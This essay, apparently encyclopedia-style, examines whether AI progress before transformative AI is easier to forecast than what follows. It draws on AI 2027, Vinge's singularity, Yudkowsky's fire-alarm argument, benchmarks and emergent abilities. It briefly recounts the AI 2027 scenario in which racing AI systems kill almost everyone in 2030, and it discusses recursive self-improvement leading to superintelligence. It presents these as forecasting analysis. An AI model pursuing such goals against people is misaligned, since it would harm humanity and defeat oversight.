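# Is the approach to transformative AI more predictable than what comes after it?

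## What the question compares

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters commonly treat the time before its arrival and the time after as two different kinds of problem. The time before seems predictable to them because computing power, spending and test scores have grown along fairly smooth curves, which they can extend. The time after seems unpredictable to them for a reason that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous: people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do.

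Some people who forecast both periods in detail make the same assumption. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a dated scenario that runs from mid-2025 past the arrival of superhuman AI. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, and their stated goal was predictive accuracy. They also called their job "an impossible task" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, with even less in the past to learn from.

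It is hard to tell whether the approach to transformative AI is more predictable than what comes after it, because the two sides of the comparison usually differ in several ways at once.

### Where the threshold lies

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy roughly as above, as AI that brings on a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says most people who met this definition misunderstood it. Part of the difficulty may be that the definition depends on AI's effect on the world. A system could have the necessary abilities well before factories, hospitals and armies change much, so observers could confirm only in hindsight that transformative AI had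 arrived.

Other authors put the line elsewhere. Economists often tie it to ability. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes the prospect as systems that match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will count progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", using a popular name for the point where AI-driven change outruns human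 understanding, but Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this.

These disagreements affect which data count as evidence about the approach and which about the aftermath. The approach is the period before transformative AI, including the years in which AI only partly automates its own development. The aftermath begins once transformative AI exists. By the Industrial Revolution standard, the world in December 2026 is presumably still in the approach, so what forecasters got right or wrong about 2026 is evidence about that period. Someone who takes Altman at his word would count it as the first evidence about the aftermath.

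Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort then yields a more capable model. Whether each cycle is faster than the last depends on how strongly each step affects the next.

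Takeoff is the transition from AI that greatly speeds up AI research to AI far beyond human ability. It usually ends in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar length by compounding many small speed-ups. Such a takeoff could easily begin in the approach and finish in the aftermath, so the last year before the threshold need not resemble the ordinary years before it.

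Davidson's post also shows that evidence about one side can be weaker evidence about the other. It responds to a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was much closer than it had seemed. The report only moderately changed Davidson's view on whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, since computing power might still become a bottleneck.

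### What a forecaster might be predicting

How predictable the approach is depends on the kind of forecast. Forecasters try to predict at least four things: when something happens, how capable AI systems are at a given time, what society does with them, and how things end. *AI 2027* includes all four, so it is a convenient example.

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were somewhat later because their probability distributions had a long tail of late dates. A forecaster can therefore name 2027 as the best guess while thinking a later arrival more probable than not. The date also depends on which event is being forecast. When the interviewer asked Lifland about "superhuman AI", Lifland asked which kind, because "the answer changes depending on what milestone you're talking about".

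The scenario's levels include how much AI speeds up AI research (1.5 times in early 2026) and when it can take over coding entirely. Its social forecasts include China stealing an American company's model, the government becoming more involved, and a committee voting on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, a short slowdown happens to be enough to make the American systems safe.

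Lifland's team found computing power easier to forecast than the goals an advanced AI would have. Lifland says that they forecast computing power early and could adjust the forecasts later without changing the story much. They also had to choose the AI's goals, and he recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. That choice was close to guesswork, even though the scenario's ending depended on it. A period can therefore be legible in only some respects, where legible means that an informed outsider can work out its course from available data in time to act.

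A fair comparison uses the same target for both periods, but a casual one can easily switch targets. Confidence about predicting the approach tends to rest on levels, such as next year's test scores, while pessimism about predicting the aftermath tends to concern society and how things will end. Nobody has shown that the politics of 2027 are easier to predict than the test scores of 2032.

### The measures of capability

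Levels have by far the most data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses results from models that took several of the same tests to estimate simultaneously how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks.

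METR's time horizon expresses an AI's capability as a length of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It has an AI attempt the same tasks, fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The name misleads people, because a two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the AI can work alone. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

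The measure is also less precise than its graph makes it look. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the measure's main authors complained that people overstate its precision. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that measurement was getting harder. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

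Pretraining loss is a lower-level measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, which is what it first learns to do. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so lower is better. Researchers often convert it to perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures it on a fixed set of text from its codebase that is kept out of training.

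However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. The loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

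A forecaster could predict any of these curves correctly and still get the date of transformative AI wrong, because nobody knows what score an AI system would need to reach to be transformative.

### How to tell whether something is predictable

Forecasters state probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. The basic check is calibration across many forecasts. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave an 80% chance, about 80% should happen.

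The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between a forecast's stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Forecast of 80%, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 80%, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% ten times, and sees eight of the ten events happen, averages 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%.

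A perfectly calibrated forecaster who averages 0.16 may still have added no information. If events of this kind happen 80% of the time, a rule that always gives 80% also averages 0.16. This is why forecasters report skill, usually as 1 minus the ratio of their score to the score of a simple baseline. Here the skill is 0.36 against a constant forecast of 50%, and zero against the rule that always gives 80%. For AI capabilities, a demanding baseline is that the existing trend continues. An expert who beats a forecast of no change but does worse than the trend baseline has shown that AI progress is predictable, but also that predicting it didn't require an expert.

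A good forecasting record over many questions shows that the subject was predictable, but a bad record may only show that those particular forecasters were bad at it. Transformative AI arrives at most once, and nobody can check calibration on a single event, so the evidence has to come from many smaller questions around it or from other technologies.

An accurate forecast is also of little use if it comes too late. Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns, and delays in measurement shorten it. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come well after that. Outsiders face a worse problem when the data never reach them, because a process that is fairly predictable to people inside a company can then be illegible to everybody else. Cotra notes that the public version of METR's report on Anthropic omits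 most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

### Holding lead time equal

The ordinary comparison goes wrong because it doesn't account for lead time. The aftermath is further from today than the approach, and forecasts of almost anything get worse with distance. Forecasts of the aftermath should therefore be worse even if the arrival of transformative AI doesn't itself make events harder to predict.

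Lifland's hypothetical of a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens helps show how strong this effect is. The best guess for any given month is that nothing crazy will happen, but a scenario built from such guesses ends up far too calm. If one such event is enough to ruin a forecaster's picture of the world, a picture of next month has a 97% chance of holding up, a picture of the world a year away has a 69% chance, and a picture of the world two years away has a 48% chance. Now suppose transformative AI arrives exactly one year from today and the monthly risk stays at 3% throughout. The forecaster's picture of the year after it arrives will hold up worse than the picture of the year before. This will look like a failure of foresight at the threshold, even though the forecast is worse only because the second year is further away.

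A fair test compares predictions of the year before the threshold and the year after it, made with the same lead time. In the example, the two years are equally hard to predict. A forecaster looking twelve months ahead has a 69% chance of keeping the picture intact, whether they stand one year before the threshold or at it. If the monthly risk instead jumped to 10% once transformative AI existed, the chance for the forecaster at the threshold would drop to 28%. Only a drop like that, at the same lead time, would be evidence that the threshold itself matters.

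Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive also complicates the comparison. A forecast made in 2026 about 2030 has to cover both the case where it has arrived and the case where it hasn't, so the forecast can be vague even if the forecaster has a clear idea of each. Forecasters should instead be asked what the first year after arrival would look like, whenever it comes.

It remains open whether the test should measure distance in calendar time or in progress. If AI research runs at twice its old pace, a forecast one year ahead has to cover what used to be two years of progress, and it may be less accurate for that reason alone. Someone who wants to know whether the laws of AI progress break down at the threshold might reasonably correct for the pace. But a government that needs a year to pass a law has to plan a year ahead whatever the pace, so calendar time is the measure that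 matters to it.

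## The case that only the aftermath is opaque

The idea that foresight fails once machines outthink people is much older than the benchmarks forecasters now use. It grew out of a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1950s obituary of his colleague John von Neumann. The conversation was about the accelerating pace of technology, which Ulam wrote seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

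In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

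Vinge turned the idea into a claim about prediction in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. As an example from his own trade, he said that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both thought the future would become unknowable, but Vinge's reason was that "the creative impetus would not be from us".

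### Signs of the approach

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in his talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He said that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yet he treated the years before that point as open to ordinary forecasting. Relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over previous decades, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

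He also listed symptoms to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment became real. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he started writing in the 1960s, an idea might take decades to spread. By 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. If the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would have managed to automate the design work.

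In 1998 Vinge added a sign that has held up well. If engineers kept building large systems by deterministic methods, he would bet on stagnation. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems. *AI 2027* quotes OpenAI comparing the training of its models to training a dog. Vinge also expected the most effective research groups to stop running short of scientists and engineers. AI companies now try to measure something close to this when they estimate how much of their research AI can do.

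Ten years later, Vinge still thought events were on course. He said in a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), that progress toward the singularity had gone along "without too many great surprises".

Vinge made one exception, for the event that sets off the runaway. He thought it would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. So on his account, people can tell that the threshold is getting closer but can't predict the exact day they will cross it.

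### The argument in steps

The view amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the threshold, progress depends on inputs that people control and can measure, such as computing power, money and researchers.
2. After the threshold, the main actors are smarter than the forecaster.
3. Predicting a smarter agent's choices would require being as smart as the agent.
4. Models built on human history therefore stop applying.

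Measurable inputs are a good reason to expect forecasts of those inputs to hold up, but they help much less with predicting dates. Good got the century wrong, and Vinge's range was 25 years wide and still had about four years to run in December 2026. Vinge also wasn't confident that the approach would lead to a singularity. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) ranks the possible futures by likelihood and puts a very hard takeoff first, one that might last about a hundred hours. Second is no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Vinge may have read the hardware curve correctly, but his two most likely futures were so different that the curve did little to help him predict the outcome.

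LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, summarises an argument for the claim about smarter agents. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you aren't one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the resulting view the event horizon thesis and attributed it to Vinge. It holds that once superintelligence exists, the results will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier technologies were not.

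The defence depends on the word "always". The proof shows that a superintelligence will make some choices that people fail to predict, but not how many or which ones. A chess player who can't guess a strong program's next move can still expect to lose to it. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals could predict that it would probably achieve them, even without knowing how. This is a serious reply, but it requires knowing those goals, and Lifland's team could do little more than guess them.

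*AI 2027* and Vinge both take for granted that a smarter mind would be far better at planning. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) disputes this with an experiment on a very simple equation:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁² − 1.9, starting from *x* = 0.5

The equation is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting value grow until they swamp the prediction. If the starting value is off by one part in ten billion, the forecast fails after 49 steps. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it only to 74 steps. The reason is that errors grow roughly exponentially. If an initial error ε multiplies by *e*^λ at each step, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast lasts for about

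*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

steps. Every tenfold gain in precision therefore buys the same small extension, here about four steps, for a human or for a superintelligence.

The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be barely more capable than people. That doesn't follow, because agents can often control a process they can't predict, and small advantages add up in a contest. By the paper's own estimate, a chess player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60% to 70% of games. Chaos still weakens the event horizon thesis, because chaotic systems are hard to predict on both sides of the threshold and so give no reason to think that only the aftermath is opaque. Even a forecaster with poor measurements, however, could have predicted that *x* always stays between −2 and 2.

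### Vinge and his critics

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) is the most careful early examination of Vinge's claim. Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week public debate followed on a mailing list. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds, and he was surprised that these commenters mostly objected to the word "unknowable".

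Vinge often compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. This comparison is harder to answer than the argument about always predicting, because forecasters can only give probabilities to outcomes they can describe, and a goldfish can't describe human institutions such as mortgages. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas creatures that can, such as humans, should be able to understand higher minds at least in general terms, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had even come to find something like Hanson's picture plausible, in which a being's conscious part is no deeper than a person's but it has extraordinary intuition because so much more goes on beneath consciousness.

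Finney (1998), a programmer, questioned whether the animals in such comparisons are as clueless as claimed. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals. Since some people do try to catch butterflies, this is a correct prediction about humans at the level of detail that matters to a butterfly. Lice and cockroaches do even better and thrive alongside people. Finney expected humans to manage predictions of this kind about posthumans. However, butterflies evolved their caution over a very long time, as the less cautious ones were killed. People would need their rough model of superintelligence before they had any experience of it.

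The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody can know anything about the aftermath, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because they can't tell what their actions would lead to. Hanson complained that "unknowable" had already become a mental block, and that Vinge's fans were scolding people who tried to think past it. He asked Vinge to scold them back. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he agreed that if takeoff was gradual, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

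Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that the laws of physics and the theory of computation limit what any mind can do, so people can already rule out some futures. But he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. That is a large exception, since those institutions are what most people want to know about.

Vinge ended up defending a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found this hard to object to. Nine days later he gave up on the debate, complaining that Vinge's concept seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

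Hanson was too harsh, because the milder claim still implies that the aftermath will be harder to foresee than the approach, though it no longer implies that the aftermath is completely opaque. If progress merely becomes less understandable, we need to know how much less, and for which kinds of forecast. Hanson later tried to answer part of this in an essay that applied ordinary economics to the world after the singularity. According to Hanson, Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks" into the later part.

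### Drawing the curve straight through

The inventor Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the singularity but treats the threshold differently. His 1999 chart of computing power, which *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reproduces, extends a smooth exponential curve into the middle of this century. On projections of this kind, one machine overtakes the combined computing power of all humans by 2050, and the curve continues to rise afterwards.

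Vinge accepted extending hardware curves, since his own predicted dates relied on one. He and Kurzweil disagree about how much such a curve reveals. It can be used to predict the computing power available in a given year, but not what the machines will do with it. Kurzweil could be exactly right about the hardware of 2050 even if Vinge was right that nobody in 1999 could have described the society around it.

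The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a better reason to expect a smooth transition. When Vinge first used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, Moravec objected only to the word. He said that people who took part in the transition would find it perfectly intelligible, and that he intended "to ride that curve". Vinge told Orban that his own claim might be moot if humans became smarter along the way.

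Moravec replies that someone at the threshold, looking a year ahead, might have enhanced abilities or AI advisers that nobody had a year earlier. The year after the threshold could then be as predictable to them as the year before it was to their predecessors. But this doesn't help a government in 2026 prepare for the 2030s, because it has to plan with the abilities and advisers it has now.

### The break at the end of 2026

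*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains the most precise modern version of the view. Kokotajlo and colleagues pause the story at the end of 2026 to explain why their uncertainty "increases substantially" from there. Up to that point, they had mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research enough that progress departs from those trends, and they call these dynamics "inherently much less predictable". They thought the scenario's year-long climb from research engineering to superhuman ability could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

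The scenario's numbers show why the lines bend when they do. Its speed-up applies only to algorithmic progress, and grows from 1.5-fold in early 2026 to threefold by January 2027. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress runs at about 1.25 times the old pace in early 2026 and twice the old pace by January 2027. A forecaster who ignored the feedback would be slightly off at first and badly off a year later.

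They also admit that the forecast for 2025 and 2026 is firmer partly because those years are nearer, which is the lead-time effect and isn't specific to AI. But Kokotajlo's earlier forecast suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation. In 2021 he set out to write a forecast that ran to artificial general intelligence and beyond, but he "chickened out" and published only the part up to 2026. He was willing to go five years ahead then, yet in 2025 his team's confidence dropped after less than two. If distance alone had set the limit, it should have moved several years later between the two forecasts. It stayed at 2026, though one man's willingness to forecast is slim evidence.

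The break in *AI 2027* also comes earlier than Vinge's argument implies. In January 2027 of the scenario, the leading AI is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but it chooses what to study only as well as a below-average scientist at the company. It isn't yet smarter than the people forecasting it, so the argument about smarter minds can't explain why the forecast gets worse. The cause is feedback, which starts while humans are still in charge. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right, the last stretch of the approach, when a warning would be most useful, is hard to predict too.

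## The case that the approach gives no clear warning either

In *AI 2027*, forecasters have some usable trends until about a year before superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2017) expected less warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he wrote that he thought the approach to AGI would look much the same to most people, including most AI researchers, until very near the end.

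The essay makes two claims. The first is that the signs will always be open to dispute. The second, which gives the essay its title, is that people who see disputable signs of danger don't react until it is socially safe to do so. Only the first claim bears directly on whether the approach is predictable.

### The smoke-filled room

That claim rests on an experiment by Latané and Darley, reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

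- Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- Of the students who sat with two actors playing unconcerned participants, 10% did.
- In eight groups of three real participants, somebody reported it in only three.

The last result is worse than it looks, because if three people each independently had a 75% chance of reacting, at least one would react 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reacted in only 38% of the groups, which is what you would expect if each member had only about a one in seven chance.

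The usual explanation is that everybody tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everybody sees calm people. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He couldn't recall ever hearing an alarm that had meant a real fire.

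But most of the students who were alone took the smoke seriously enough to act, so the experiment doesn't show that danger is hard to see coming. If the approach to AGI resembles the experiment, an informed outsider could follow it from the available data, and the failure would be in how people responded as a group. Yudkowsky needs other arguments for the claim that the signs will be unclear.

### Why the signs might stay disputable

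Yudkowsky suspects that experts who call AGI decades away are reporting how hard their own work feels. That feeling is a poor gauge of how far away AGI is, because researchers at the frontier are always working on things that are barely possible, so their work stays hard even as their tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how long ago the whole field would have struggled to do what one computer science graduate could now do in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

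Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% or 60%. Yudkowsky argued that someone who can't say what is impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about ten. This is a fair criticism of the panel, but it tells us less about forecasters who extend trends, because he asked about individual feats and they mostly forecast the level a trend will reach.

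A breakthrough also arrives when the best-informed team is ready for it, while everyone else judges how close it is from what they themselves know. Even the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi badly misjudged how close they were to their own successes. People outside today's AI companies are in a worse position to judge, since they can't examine the companies' unreleased models.

People can also explain away each milestone. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. The signs look plain in hindsight because historians know which ones mattered. Newspapers of the time carried the views of excited futurists and sober sceptics, and Yudkowsky expects that they had sounded much the same decades earlier.

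A reader's comment under the essay models this with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the roll that ends the game. AI would arrive with this little warning only if its chance of arriving stayed the same however much researchers learned. If they instead need to complete a series of steps, the expected wait shrinks with each one, but nobody knows how many remain. Yudkowsky mostly means this second problem, and he allows that confident predictions of timing may sometimes be possible one or two years ahead.

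Yudkowsky was wrong about some details. He wrote that an AI that seems smart in conversation would help convince leading scientists, and he treated having one as equivalent to already having AGI. Chatbots have since met that standard for many people, and another reader asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted. Yudkowsky overestimated what good conversation would prove. But chatbots met his standard without producing agreement, which is what his main argument would lead you to expect.

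### Do real fires have fire alarms?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (Grace, 2021), she disputes the half about alarms and concludes that there is "not really a fire alarm for fires". In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where witnesses recalled customers wanting to finish their meals.

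Grace thinks that when alarms do work, they work in several ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, carry the authority of a landlord or a fire brigade, and give nervous people something to point to other than their own nerves. None of this requires a single moment when everybody suddenly becomes free to act.

Grace also doubts that groups usually ignore smoke until they choke. Instead, someone asks whether others smell it too, someone else gets up to look, and concern grows or fades as people compare impressions. Scientists and governments responded to the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering in roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everyone. On this view, AI already has partial alarms, including the survey finding that the median machine-learning researcher gives a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

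The experiment is open to other readings. Participants who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. The median time was 20 seconds for the first person in a group and under 5 seconds for people alone. Embarrassment may explain some of this, but Grace points out that it is also reasonable to worry less when two other people see the same evidence and seem unworried.

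A LessWrong reader of *Beyond fire alarms* replied that alarms may well be rare for most risks, and that this is the problem. Grace partly concedes the point, writing that the slow process of people comparing impressions "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". In a footnote, Grace suspects that people will agree to act on AI too late.

Grace's most practical suggestion is to build alarms by choosing a measurable threshold and a response before there is any pressure to look calm. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is such an alarm. The company and Cotra still disagree about whether progress has already crossed it, but they differ by months, not decades.

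### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

There is also a technical argument, independent of anyone's psychology, that the approach gives poor warning. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) observes that a language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while particular abilities can appear abruptly. No GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly even 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

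They compared this to the weather, where a season is easier to predict than a day. Average performance over many tasks is likewise steadier than performance on any one of them. They added that a model accepts any input, so its developers may not know it has an ability until somebody happens to ask for it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes some abilities as emergent, meaning that performance stays near random until the model reaches a critical scale, then rises well above random. If the abilities that matter most behave like this, someone could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still get no warning of them.

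Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by the way they scored the answers. Suppose the chance *p* of getting one digit right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is positive and α is negative

If the scorer accepts only a fully correct answer of *k* digits, and errors are independent, the model's accuracy is *p*^*k*. With five digits, this gives:

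| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in equal steps while the middle one rises sharply. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

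Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits, performance improved smoothly, and when they used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also went through the emergent abilities other researchers reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

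A forecaster who had tracked how many digits models got wrong might have predicted GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic. But someone who needs a sum done needs every digit right, so a model can become useful abruptly even if its error rate falls smoothly. The finer measure gives warning only if someone applies it to the right task beforehand.

Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) rescored two exam benchmarks by the probability models gave the correct answer and by the Brier score. Performance still turned upward once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of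 research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not others.

Barez and colleagues also describe how the jumps and the smooth curve could both be real. A model may learn thousands of small abilities, each one suddenly, but at different times because some are useful for more of the training text than others. Added together, these sudden gains would look like a smooth curve.

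### Forecasting one ability at a time

Chance also makes new abilities harder to predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines language models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each size that differ only in their random starting point. Abilities appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs. The paper builds on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the starting point, and that the share of successes grows with size. A forecaster could therefore give a well-calibrated probability that the next model will have some ability and still not know whether it will, which is a problem when a company trains its largest model only once.

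Researchers have nonetheless made progress in predicting when an ability will appear. They can train small models further on a particular task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would, and measure how that scale shifts with the amount of extra training. According to Barez and colleagues, this predicts whether the ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions a method that extrapolates loss further, to about twenty times the computing power. If a developer's largest training run grew fourfold each year, these methods would give one year's lead time for the ability and a little over two for the loss.

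Other researchers look for early signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text. A simpler component, which keeps track of the preceding word, forms first. Models that developed this component earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The typical lead time was about 15% of the training run.

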